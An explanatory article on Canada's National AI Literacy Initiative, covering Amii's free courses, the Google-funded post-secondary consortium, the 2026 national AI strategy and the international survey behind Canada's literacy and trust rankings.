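# Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

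## What the initiative offers and who runs it

Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative is a federal program of three free courses about artificial intelligence (AI). Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, launched it in Edmonton on 9 September 2026. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), an Edmonton research institute, runs it with $13 million in federal money (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Essentials for Students takes three hours and is for post-secondary students (those at colleges, polytechnics and universities). Essentials for Educators is for schoolteachers from kindergarten to Grade 12, and Essentials for Canadians, which takes about 90 minutes, is for anyone. The "one million" in headlines about the program refers to the post-secondary students the government expects to reach (up to one million), not to people already enrolled or the general public.

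The launch-day release, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026), gives the expected reach, which also includes more than 50,000 teachers. Much of the coverage shortened this description. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026) has the wrong group in its headline and the right one in its opening sentence. Amii (2026) wrote "1 million learners" in the title of its own announcement. Eleanor Olszewski, one of the ministers quoted in the release, gave the figure as $13 million rather than "up to" $13 million in the full text from Canada NewsWire (2026).

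The initiative launched three months after Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on 4 June 2026 as part of AI for All, the new national AI strategy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The public course came last in the schedule, with Amii setting its launch for 4 December. Solomon gave the course's length in an interview that Jesse Cole (2026) reported for the technology news site BetaKit, in *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*.

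### AI, generative AI and agents

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as translating a sentence or spotting a tumour on a scan. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to fit many examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote for the task. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request, as chatbots do. It composes its answers from patterns in its training material, so an answer can be fluent but false.

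An AI agent is a system that works through the steps towards a goal with little human direction, for instance by searching the web, opening files and running programs. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI agents change what a literacy program needs to teach. People can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but when they give a job to an agent, they have to decide beforehand what it may access or change, and they may see only the result. This difference matters immediately to the Canadian government because its strategy also promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents".

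### What counts as AI literacy

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) defines AI literacy as enough understanding to recognize AI, judge what it produces and decide for oneself where it belongs in one's life. The department also lists practical skills that should follow from this understanding: identifying bias, misinformation, privacy risks and unsafe uses.

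Definitions used in education overlap a lot with that one. York University's *AI Literacy in Postsecondary Education* (2025) collects several for its teaching staff. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wants people to understand the basics of how AI works, evaluate its use in teaching and research critically, and stay alert to bias and misuse. The Digital Education Council's definition covers the knowledge and skills needed to understand, interact with and assess AI. For schools, the Canadian non-profit Digital Moment has drafted a framework based on understanding, using, questioning and applying AI. Its *Building AI Literacy Together* adds that learners don't need to become machine learning experts, and that they should consider AI's social and environmental effects as well as how it works.

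Amii's own wording focuses more on tools. In a May 2026 report on preparing an AI-ready workforce, Amii (2026) describes AI literacy as the basic competencies people need to use AI tools, evaluate them and communicate with them. Amii credits the definition to a federal working group's report, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Because the definition predates today's AI agents, it describes a person working with a tool and barely covers supervising a system that acts alone. When Amii asked leaders of post-secondary institutions what graduates need, they went well beyond these basics, mentioning legal and ethical knowledge, judgment about when to use AI at all, skill in writing instructions for chatbots, and the ability to learn new systems as they arrive.

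None of these definitions includes a benchmark for AI literacy. In an interview for BetaKit, *Q&A* (2026), Jesse Cole asked Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, what the benchmark for an "AI literate" Canadian would be. Linke was not sure he had a specific metric, but said his team keeps using the word "agency", by which he meant that teachers should be able to bring AI into classrooms successfully and that other Canadians should be able to deal with it at work and at home. This is a reasonable aim for a teacher to have, but it is hard to audit. Someone can count how many people finish a course, but without an agreed measure there is no official answer to whether those people now have agency.

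### Understand, use, build

The government divides its literacy work into three parts: understanding AI, using AI and building AI. Understanding AI means knowing roughly what it is, how it works and where it fails. Using it means getting something done with it, such as drafting a letter and then checking the draft. Building it means making AI systems or products that contain them. The launch release describes this last part as "for those who choose" it.

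The three parts are assigned to quite different programs. A chart in the strategy lists a barrier, a remedy and a hoped-for result for each. For understanding, the barrier is low AI literacy and uneven access across the country, and the remedy is free literacy programs, with libraries and civic groups as partners. For using, the barrier is pressure on workers to retrain while entry-level jobs shrink, and the remedies are job placements, mid-career retraining and routes through colleges and polytechnics. For building, the barrier is worldwide competition for technical talent, and the government proposes research chairs and fellowships.

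Under that plan, the free courses mainly serve the first stage. They also contribute to the second, since the student course includes workplace skills, but the government does not consider instruction alone enough there. According to the strategy, Canadians also need experience with AI tools, and post-secondary students will get priority. The government has assigned the training of people who build AI to programs other than these three-hour courses.

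The three courses also treat AI literacy somewhat differently. Linke described the student course as more about readiness for work, the public course as more civic, and the teachers' course as looking at AI in the context of education.

### Knowing about AI and being willing to use it

A person can understand AI well and still decline to use it. A doctor may keep a chatbot away from patient files because she knows how often it invents references. It is just as common for people to use chatbots every day with no idea how they work. Knowledge and willingness affect each other, but an increase in one does not guarantee an increase in the other.

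In its strategy, the government treats low literacy and low trust as two separate "binding constraints" on wider use of AI, and it cites a country ranking for each from an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. It reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they learn to use it, and will use it only if they trust it. If both conditions are necessary, removing one obstacle may achieve little while the other remains. A course can teach people how AI works, but it has less influence on whether they trust the companies that sell it or the laws that are supposed to protect their data. The government puts privacy and online safety legislation under a different part of the strategy.

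The official definition of literacy is also in some tension with the strategy's economic goals. The definition includes deciding where AI belongs, so an informed refusal counts as a success. But the strategy's target for business, to raise the share of firms using AI from about 12 to 60 percent by 2034, measures only use. A course could make its students more discerning without changing that share. It might even make people who had overestimated AI's reliability less enthusiastic about it. Besides, a firm's owners and managers decide whether to adopt AI, and they may never take the course and have to consider costs as well as what they know about AI.

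### The department, the minister and the institutes

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department for industry and research, published both the strategy and the launch release. Carney created the post of AI minister in May 2025, and Solomon, a former broadcaster, is the first person to hold it. His full title is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, and he is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario. He has no separate AI department, so the innovation department carries out his policies.

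Amii is separate from the government. Rebecca Bruni (2025), writing for the law firm Goodmans, describes it as a non-profit and a joint effort of the Alberta government and the University of Alberta. It is one of three national AI institutes, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, each grew up around a famous researcher in its top scientific role: Richard Sutton at Amii, Yoshua Bengio at Mila and Geoffrey Hinton at Vector. All three researchers helped develop the methods behind modern machine learning, and Canadian ministers are referring to this work when they say that the country helped create AI.

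The institutes owe their national role to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017, which is separate from the 2026 strategy. The federal government announced it in March 2017 with $125 million, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization, administered the money, according to Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2017). CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* describes the 2017 strategy as the first national AI strategy in the world. Michael Smith (2017) reported in the magazine University Affairs that the three centres would receive money over five years and in return would hire more scientists, do more research and train more students. The Logic notes that each institute also received significant provincial funding.

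The students trained under the 2017 strategy were future specialists. The innovation department's *Why artificial intelligence matters* gives the strategy's purpose as strengthening Canada's lead in AI research and enlarging its pool of skilled experts. The first phase, which ran to 2022, funded the institutes and university research chairs, according to the department's page on the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Later budgets added work on standards and on helping businesses use AI. In 2019 the three institutes together trained a little over 1,200 students, according to an Accenture report cited by The Logic. A good record of training researchers is not evidence that an institute can teach the basics to up to a million students in three hours each. But Amii was already offering introductory courses and classroom materials before the federal government asked it to lead the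 initiative.

### Why Ottawa cannot put the course in a curriculum

Canada has no federal department of education. The Constitution Act of 1867 gives the ten provinces exclusive power to make laws about education, and federal statutes give the three territories comparable responsibility. According to CMEC, the council of provincial and territorial education ministers, Canada therefore has 13 school systems, each with its own curricula. CMEC says the provinces also have exclusive authority over education policies and programs after high school.

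The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026), which represents more than 370,000 educators, says that schooling falls "mostly" under the provinces and territories. Ottawa's role is limited to running some education programs in areas the constitution assigns to it, such as national defence and prisons, and helping to fund education through payments to the provinces, according to the textbook chapter *The Structure of Canadian Schooling*. Neither power lets a federal minister add a unit on AI to Grade 9 or require one for a college diploma.

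Ottawa can pay for a course and invite others to use it, and the whole initiative works this way. Colleges and universities choose whether to join the consortium, the group of institutions that can offer the student course. Each member then decides whether to make the course compulsory, offer it as an option or only link to it on a website. The teachers' course trains teachers, but what pupils then learn depends on the provincial curriculum and how much room the teacher finds in it. School boards may add the material to their own staff training. The public course is offered through community organizations, which do not need an education ministry's permission.

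A province can bring AI into its classrooms far more directly than the federal government can. In April 2026, Alberta's government, which also writes the curriculum its teachers follow, agreed to a three-year, $2.7 million partnership with Amii to expand AI learning kits for teachers across the province (Amii, 2026). That is about a fifth of the federal sum, for one province's schools.

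## Amii's earlier courses and the Google grant, 2023 to mid-2026

Alberta's $2.7 million deal extended school materials that Amii had been developing since 2023. The federal initiative also built on Amii's existing work. Its student course began in a program for colleges and universities that Google's philanthropic arm funded. In the June 2026 strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada presented federal support as a way to expand training that Amii already ran.

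### A university course and kits for schools

Amii's 2023 course for university students was much longer than anything in the federal program. On 12 September 2023, Amii and the University of Alberta announced Artificial Intelligence Everywhere, a three-credit online course that students in any degree program could take from January 2024, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii and U of A launch AI literacy course for all*. Adam White and Alona Fyshe, computing scientists at the university and Amii fellows, designed it without fixed class times, according to the student newspaper The Gateway's *U of A partnering with Amii to offer AI literacy course*.

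The course needed no technical background and included projects, simulations and case studies, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A to offer pioneering AI education to all undergraduate students* (2023). The university planned to base a certificate on it, and that certificate is now open to undergraduates in any discipline. The partners also hoped to offer the course at other institutions. But the course that Amii eventually offered across the country is much shorter. It takes three hours, while the three-credit university course takes up a good part of a student's term.

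Amii started working with schools a few months before the university course. Its *AI in the Classroom* dates the pilot to May 2023, with 58 high school teachers from across Alberta. Kowalchuk, an educator who worked on the pilot and was studying generative AI in teaching for a doctorate, helped recruit 80 teachers, according to the Edmonton magazine Edify. She asked them what worried them about AI, whether they used it and what would help them teach it. Amii used their answers to make four learning kits, with ready-made classroom materials on subjects such as generative AI and AI's effect on industries. National Research Council Canada's *AI Literacy in K-12* lists one federal grant for this work, $10,000 for teacher training between August 2024 and August 2025, which was tiny compared with later grants.

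Counts of how far the kits have spread differ widely. In June 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada credited Amii with reaching over 1,000 teachers in more than 400 schools and supporting AI lessons for over 60,000 students. Five weeks earlier, Amii had reported 5,000 teachers trained, 975 schools reached and 127,000 students "impacted". The department was probably using older numbers. Elsewhere in the strategy, it promised to double teacher training to more than 3,000 educators, which implies a starting point of about 1,500. That matches Amii's April count of teachers actively using its resources, which may be the most informative figure because it is far below the number trained. By September, Amii was reporting more than 6,600 teachers trained and about 2,370 with access to the kits.

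Some of Amii's training for beginners had a fee. From May 2026 the University of Alberta's continuing education arm offered Amii's AI Literacy for Everyone, a $139-a-year subscription to four foundational courses and more than 100 shorter modules and webinars, according to the university's *Amii and U of A launch critical workforce-ready AI training platform* (2026).

### Google's grant and the consortium

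Google Canada (2025) announced on 21 May 2025 that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, would give Amii $5 million for a national program. Amii would form a consortium of 25 post-secondary institutions, develop teaching materials with them and reach 125,000 students. It named the program AI Workforce Readiness. According to Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness*, institutions pay nothing to take part because the grant covers curriculum work, running the consortium, research and some travel.

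In BetaKit's *Google grants Amii $5 million to help post-secondary schools develop AI curricula*, Linke said he wanted the program to help mainly students outside computer science, because computer science already had more teaching about AI. A little later, Google made the grant part of a larger fund that also paid the First Nations Technology Council in Vancouver, the Toronto non-profit Skills for Change and the Toronto Public Library, according to BetaKit's *Google allocates $13 million in funding to strengthen Canada’s AI workforce*. The fund totalled about $13 million, the same amount as the federal money for the 2026 initiative, but the two sums are separate.

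The consortium exceeded its planned size almost immediately. In October 2025, Amii welcomed 29 institutions, including the University of Waterloo, McMaster University and many small colleges (Amii, 2025). Thirteen were in Alberta and the rest were in British Columbia, Manitoba and Ontario, so the national consortium had no members in Quebec or the Atlantic provinces at that point. Membership reached 42 in December and 57 by June 2026.

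Members received an introductory course called Module 0, which the federal program later renamed Essentials for Students. Amii supplied the course, with slides, activities and assessments, as a file that an institution could load into its own online learning system. Members could also get instructor training, teaching packages for particular fields, and up to $2,000 a year for travel to Upper Bound, Amii's annual AI conference.

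Member institutions could leave the course optional. At Saint Mary's University in Halifax, students and staff had to search for Module 0 in the university's learning system and enrol themselves, and those who finished the quiz at the end got a badge. The member institutions' total enrolment (over 500,000 students for the first 29) is therefore only an upper limit on how many students took the course.

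### The figure of 125,000 students

The program's best-known figure, 125,000 students, has changed meaning at least twice. When Google announced the grant, the program was to reach that many students, with no mention of a year. By October 2025 the figure had become annual, and Amii's timetable was about 9,000 students by May 2026, then 125,000 a year in 2027 and 2028. Eight months later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote in the strategy that Amii "already trains 125,000 students annually".

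This was wrong by Amii's own timetable, under which the program would not reach that pace until 2027. On the day the strategy came out, Amii more carefully described the program as one "to train" more than 125,000 students a year. Amii has not published a count showing whether it reached the 9,000.

The difference matters for judging the federal promise of up to a million students. If Amii were already training 125,000 a year, as the department said, it would reach a million in eight years without growing. Starting from a target of 9,000 by the first spring, it would have to grow almost fourteenfold to reach that pace.

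Google also described Amii's curriculum packages as further along than they were. In December 2025, Sabrina Geremia, the head of Google Canada, praised Amii for "launching" them across 41 institutions. Her statement appeared in Amii's *Five AI Learning Resources Now in Development* (2025), and as that title suggests, the packages were not yet ready to teach.

### How a curriculum package is made

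Module 0 is the same for all students, whatever their field. The packages are meant to cover what it leaves out, which is how people in a particular field use AI and where AI goes wrong there. A typical package has readings, case studies, videos, lab exercises and assessments that an instructor can add to an existing course.

Amii asks consortium members for proposals and then pairs instructors who know the field with its own machine learning educators and course designers. Work on the first five packages began in December 2025. The nursing package had the most partners, with contributors from the University of British Columbia Okanagan, Bow Valley College, MacEwan University and the British Columbia Institute of Technology. It covers uses such as supporting clinical decisions and predicting which patients need closer monitoring. The other four cover early childhood education, technical communication,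 computational biology, and finance and accounting. Amii (2026) announced five more packages in June, on journalism, logistics, cybersecurity, academic research, and accounting as a package of its own.

The biology package, for example, is for students in biology and health sciences. Nick Inglis, a biology instructor at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia, helped develop it, according to the university's *KPU joins national initiative to advance AI workforce readiness for students* (2026). Students use image analysis tools to look for disease in photographs of leaves and for malaria in microscope images of blood. They also use AI to tell cell types apart from gene expression data (measurements of how active each gene is). They then evaluate how accurate each tool's output is and whether it needs adjusting, and consider how gaps in the data can make a medical tool less accurate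 or less fair.

First-year students would get an introduction, and upper-level students would do more advanced work. Inglis wants students with no background in mathematics or computer science to be able to use the tools "without needing to know everything happening under the hood". That seems sensible for a biology course. A student who has seen a classifier miss malaria parasites in a blood sample has probably learned something about AI's limits that she would not learn from a general warning, even if she cannot explain how the classifier works.

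Each institution decides where the material goes. Portage College, for example, chooses which of its programs try AI content first (*Portage Joins Amii's AI Workforce Readiness Program*). Much then depends on individual instructors. *Preparing an AI-Ready Workforce* (Signal49 Research, 2026), based on interviews with 38 senior leaders of post-secondary institutions, found that students' exposure to AI came mainly from the efforts of individual faculty members, not from any institutional plan. Many of the leaders described faculty resistance, and the reasons they gave included extra work, privacy risks, a lack of training and a wish to keep control over what and how to teach. A free package reduces the work, but an instructor who wants to keep AI out of a course can ignore it.

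None of this had been properly tested before the federal launch. In June 2026, Amii expected the first five packages to be in classrooms that fall.

### What the pilot measured

Amii had planned to give members early access to Module 0 in fall 2025 and roll it out fully in the winter 2026 term. All members had access from December 2025 and ran their own pilots, which varied in size. Amii declared the module "officially ready to launch" in June 2026, after what it called a successful nationwide pilot.

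Amii cited feedback from institutions as evidence of that success. It surveyed members after the Upper Bound conference in May, and the improvements it was making at the time were to the module's compatibility with members' different learning systems. This feedback was useful to have before offering a course to hundreds of thousands of people, but Amii published no count of students who started or finished, no quiz scores and no comparison of what students knew before and after. The pilot showed that colleges and universities could run the course and that more of them wanted to join. It was still unclear whether students had learned anything from the course when the government adopted it.

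In May 2026, the program published two studies that Amii had commissioned. Amii's *Building a Future-Ready Workforce* (2026) summarizes both. For one, the Business + Higher Education Roundtable, a non-profit that brings together large companies and post-secondary institutions, interviewed employers about the skills they now want. The employers stressed judgment, critical thinking and adaptability, along with the ability to fit AI into a job and check its output. The other was Signal49's study of institutional leaders. Neither study tested Module 0 on students.

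Amii also wrote that it had developed Module 0 in response to the employers' demands, but it had described the module's length and main sections in October 2025, about seven months before the employer study came out. Amii commissioned the study, so it may well have seen early findings.

Signal49 disclosed Amii's financial support. Its recommendations included a common national baseline for AI literacy, which institutes such as Amii would help define, and free teaching materials that institutions could share, which Amii was already producing. The advice may be right, and most of the leaders interviewed wanted a common standard, but given Amii's support, it is not independent evidence that Amii's version works.

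### A company's money in a public course

Google sells AI products, and it paid for the program in which a publicly funded course began. This raises the concern that its funding shaped what students learn. Google could have influenced the content without writing any of it, by preferring to fund a course that assumes people will use AI and teaches them to use it well over one that gives equal attention to reasons not to use it.

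Google said it wanted more people to use AI. Geremia told BetaKit that Canada had led in research, "but we need to get there on the adoption". In its announcement, Google Canada called better AI skills, knowledge and confidence the first step towards wider use. It also cited an estimate, from a report on Google's own economic impact in Canada, that generative AI could add $230 billion to the country's economy.

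Amii says its own experts wrote the course. Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here*, a page for students and faculty, adds that they built it on UNESCO's AI competency framework for students and that it teaches concepts, limitations and ethics that apply to any AI tool. Linke had described a somewhat different plan to BetaKit in May 2025, saying the consortium would determine the substance of the curriculum because Amii did not want to be "overly prescriptive". In practice, Amii wrote the core course and took feedback on it, while members helped write the packages. A steering committee of ten guides the program, with three seats for member institutions and the others for people from industry, education and workforce organizations. Amii does not say on its program page whether Google has a seat.

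Faculty and researchers do not seem to have published criticism of this particular grant. The closest is an August 2026 article in the Canadian public policy magazine Policy Options (2026). It argues that educators and students should lead the design of AI literacy programs in schools, and that the programs should put a critical understanding of AI's risks ahead of "enthusiastic adoption". The article criticizes the federal plan for schools, which then covered only about 3,000 of some 420,000 public educators. The government raised its goal to more than 50,000 the following month. Signal49's study reports faculty resistance second-hand, from interviews with administrators, and the reasons the administrators listed did not include Google's money.

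Little criticism has been published, and neither Google nor the government appears to have addressed the objection directly. Geremia said Google.org chose organizations for the fund based on their track records and their reach in their communities. When the department praised Amii's student training in the strategy, it did not mention who had paid for the training.

There is little evidence that Google's money influenced the content. The Toronto Public Library, another recipient of the same fund, told BetaKit that its training would be open about AI's privacy and safety risks and its environmental impact, so a Google grant evidently does not rule out teaching about the drawbacks. Replacing Google's money with public money would not remove the funder's interest in AI adoption, because the federal government also wants far more businesses to use AI and has set a target for it. The two sources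 of money now overlap. The federal student course reaches campuses through the consortium that Google's grant created, and Amii still describes the AI Workforce Readiness program on its web page as fully funded by Google.org.

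## The June 2026 strategy and its case for AI literacy

The literacy courses are a small part of the national strategy. The government justifies them within a wider argument that Canadians should use more AI, which it made after consulting the public for a month. Its main evidence on literacy is an international survey in which Canada did badly.

### A month of consultation

From 1 to 31 October 2025, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asked Canadians how the country should adopt AI safely, help its AI companies grow and build public trust, among other things. More than 11,300 participants submitted about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). ISED also analyzed 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts. The largest group of participants, 35 percent, came from technology and cybersecurity, and 12 percent came from academia,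 according to the consultation's web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*.

The department used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the sorting at several stages. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that national AI literacy was one of the main themes in the summary published on 2 February 2026. The summary did not include how many people had raised each theme. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the published answers. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 percent. "Training" and "education" were the ninth and tenth most common word families. Their ranking is weak evidence of demand for courses, because people also write about "training" AI models and a keyword count does not show what anyone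 wanted taught.

More than 160 civil society organizations and experts rejected the consultation, which the government had called a "national sprint". In an open letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, they asked for a deadline of 2 February 2026 and a more representative task force. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa wrote that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and that the public got no extension even though the task force's reports did not appear until early February. The 11,300 participants chose to take part, so their answers reflect the views of interested people and are a poor guide to Canadian opinion as a whole.

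### From adoption back to literacy

The strategy's six pillars are protection from AI's harms, skills and literacy for the public, adoption by businesses and government, infrastructure under Canadian control, help for Canadian AI companies, and alliances with other countries. The consulting firm KPMG puts the total commitment at more than $2.3 billion. The $13 million for the literacy courses is a little over half of one percent of that.

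Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that AI makes a country better off only when people and firms use it, so inventing it in Canada is not enough. It says use depends on know-how and trust, and cites evidence that Canadians report little AI training and little trust in AI. It therefore expects literacy programs and safety laws to increase use, leading to better jobs, better services and higher incomes. It also argues that much of the gain will go abroad unless Canada controls its own AI infrastructure.

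This argument depends on the claim that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints". Economists call a constraint binding when easing it would improve the result. Some of the department's own figures fit that claim poorly. The department ranks Canada 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 percent, although the country is supposedly near the bottom on literacy. The two rankings come from different sources, so the contrast is only suggestive. And 78 percent of firms that do not use AI told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The department calls this "a translation problem", but a general course may not help a manager find a use for AI in her own business.

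### The survey behind the rankings

Canada's rankings of 44th out of 47 countries for training and literacy and 42nd for trust come from a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The 1,025 Canadians in the sample matched the adult population on age, gender and region. KPMG helped pay for the research, and the university team carried it out independently.

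The survey measured literacy mainly by asking people about themselves:

- **Training:** whether they had taken a university course related to AI, received training at work, or had any formal or informal training elsewhere.
- **Knowledge:** how far they felt they knew about AI, were informed about its uses, understood when it was in use, and had the skills to use it appropriately.
- **Efficacy:** whether they could do things such as choose a suitable AI tool, use it skilfully and judge the accuracy of its answers.

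Of the Canadians surveyed, 24 percent reported any AI training, compared with 39 percent across all the countries. Canadians were also less likely to report moderate or high knowledge of AI (38 percent, compared with 52 percent) and to say they could use it effectively (47 percent, compared with 60 percent).

Respondents did not have to demonstrate any of this. "Any training" could mean a degree course or a lunchtime webinar. Self-ratings of skill can also mislead, because a person who has learned how often chatbots invent facts may rate her ability to check their answers lower than someone who has never noticed an invented fact.

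In the survey's only factual test, respondents had to say whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Canadians did about as well as people in the other countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022. In Canada, 33 percent were unaware that such technologies use AI, compared with 35 percent across all 17 countries in that group. An appendix labels these figures "awareness", but they match the study's figures for people who were unaware.

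### What 44th place can show

The ranks appear in an announcement from the firm's Canadian branch, KPMG (2025), which does not explain how it combined the answers on training, knowledge and efficacy. Many countries have similar scores near the bottom of its table for training. Canada ties at 24 percent with Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. The Czech Republic and Japan are at 21 percent, Germany is at 20 and Hungary is at 19.

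With a random sample of 1,025 people, a result of 24 percent has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Even if every other country's figure were exact, Canada's true rank on training alone could be anywhere from 36th to 43rd. It is more certain that Canada belongs to a large group of rich countries where few people report any training. There is a real gap between Canada's figure and the 32 percent average for advanced economies, but Canada has not fallen behind countries like Germany and Japan, even though "44th of 47" makes it sound that way.

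The top countries differ from Canada in ways that have little to do with AI literacy. Nigeria had the highest share of respondents reporting AI training, at 71 percent, followed by Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, China and India. Younger, richer and more educated people report more AI training everywhere. The average respondent was 38 in Nigeria and 50 in Canada, and 87 percent of respondents in India had a university degree, compared with 47 percent in Canada. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies overrepresented university graduates, and that online respondents there tend to be younger, more urban and better off than the general population.

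The pattern of differences between countries held after the researchers controlled for age and education. But these controls can't make up for the absence of people who weren't online to take the survey. They also don't explain why people in emerging economies are keener on AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that new technologies play a growing part in those countries' economic development, and that AI offers more where, for example, doctors are scarce. A Canadian who already has a family doctor has less to gain from a medical chatbot, however much she knows about it.

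### Does literacy lead to trust?

Benjie Thomas, chief executive of KPMG in Canada, argued in the announcement that people who understand AI better would trust it and use it more. The survey gives this some support. People with AI training were almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it. But those with training also tended to be younger and richer, and people who already like AI are presumably more likely to seek out training.

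Training and trust are only loosely related across countries. Hungary had the least training, yet its average trust score was 4.1 out of 7, well above Canada's 3.6. In Finland, 31 percent of people had some training, and trust was the lowest in the survey, at 3.2.

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. They report a standardized coefficient for each predictor, which is the expected change in trust, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was 0.11 for AI literacy, 0.23 for expected benefits and -0.08 for concern about risks. Institutional factors had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.62. These combine the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence that governments, companies and other bodies will use AI in the public interest.

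The model may understate the effect of literacy, because a course could also change what people expect from AI, which the model counts separately. The researchers also warn against inferring causes from a survey taken at one moment. Still, if the government uses this study as its guide to trust, the findings favour laws and institutions well ahead of courses. The Canadian answers are consistent with this. In KPMG's summary for Canadian readers, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 92 percent of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in Canada, and 75 percent wanted regulation. The strategy promises privacy and online safety laws but sets no timetable for them.

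The comparison with 2022 fits even less well with the idea that literacy and trust are binding constraints on AI use. The share of Canadian employees using AI at work rose from 34 to 58 percent in the roughly two years between the surveys. Meanwhile, Canadians' average rating of their own AI knowledge stayed at 2.3 out of 5, and their willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.6 out of 7. The two surveys questioned different people, and the trust comparison leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey had not asked about.

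The department may want more than casual use, since it writes that "deeper, confident integration" has yet to happen, and low literacy may be holding that back. But the survey better supports a different argument, that people need to know more because they already use AI carelessly. In KPMG's Canadian results, 55 percent had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 48 percent admitted to inappropriate use. A course that taught people to check AI output would be worthwhile even if it persuaded no one new to use AI. The survey did not test whether short courses can teach this.

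### What the government promised

The table lists the literacy promises that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada made across the strategy, with the funding it specified for each.

| Promise | For whom | Money named in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry-level AI training through the new initiative | All Canadians | None |
| AI literacy content, including practical courses and modules for particular sectors | 1 million entry-level post-secondary students | None |
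| Training and AI learning kits | More than 3,000 teachers | None |
| Literacy work with public libraries and community organizations | Every community, especially rural, remote and northern ones | None |
| CanCode, a program of free digital skills training by non-profits | Pupils from kindergarten to Grade 12 and their teachers | $30 million |
| A national platform of free and low-cost short courses, alongside a modernized federal job-matching site | Adults | $50 million over five years, from the 2025 budget |

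The strategy's largest new sum for literacy goes to CanCode, which covers coding and other technologies as well as AI. The strategy also gives no dollar figure for its promise of AI agents for students.

The promise to students had no deadline, and the meaning of "reach" was unclear. A student might count as reached after finishing a course, or after her college posted a link to it. The department also used "entry-level" sometimes for the training and sometimes for the students, so the promise could have covered a million beginners or a million students in any year taking a beginners' course.

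There is no benchmark for AI literacy. The government could track progress with the Melbourne survey, which the researchers have now run four times, but its training question is easy to satisfy. Canada has about 33 million adults. If a million of them with no previous AI training took a three-hour course, the share with training would rise from 24 percent to about 27 percent, even if they remembered nothing from it. Canada would then be level with the United Kingdom, in 35th place on training.

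Demand for the public course may be modest too. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83 percent of people across all 47 countries wanted to learn more about AI, but only 59 to 67 percent did in seven advanced economies, including Canada.

### Agency or promotion

The government presents AI literacy as a way to give people agency. In the strategy, the department wrote that Canadians should be "informed participants" instead of passive users. It also wants workers to help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. Solomon put more emphasis on using AI. White quotes him in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* as saying that the strategy would "give people the confidence to use AI safely" and help businesses adopt it.

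Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, had already called the government's approach to an AI strategy "a parody of AI boosterism" in a statement published in Canadian Lawyer's *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*. She described the official consultation as a cover for manufacturing consent. Khoo is a senior fellow at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group whose director, Ron Deibert, signed the open letter, according to Citizen Lab (2025). She told the CBC that it was hardly "a fair fight" between civil society and technology companies eager to adopt AI without regulatory guardrails, according to Citizen Lab's *Want the Federal Government to Hear Your Thoughts on AI?* (2026).

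The coalition behind the letter launched its own People's Consultation on AI in January 2026. It complained in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), that the government's questions had put economic benefits ahead of AI's harms. The coalition invited people to say whether Canada should adopt AI, as well as how.

These critics attacked the consultation and the direction of policy months before the strategy came out. They were not writing about the courses, but their objection applies there too. If the government has already decided that more AI use is good and pays for a course to increase it, the course assumes that conclusion, however balanced the individual lessons are. Students might learn to use AI responsibly but hear much less about whether a school, hospital or employer should use it at all. People usually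 have to make these decisions together, and a lesson on checking a chatbot's answers does not prepare them for that. The Policy Options article of August 2026 came closer to criticizing the courses when it called for critical understanding to come before enthusiasm.

At the launch, Carney said "AI is here" and that the remaining question was whether it would improve life for all Canadians or only a few. Solomon's office told BetaKit that the government was still working to hear from underrepresented groups and regions, but did not say how it had weighted the answers to the consultation.

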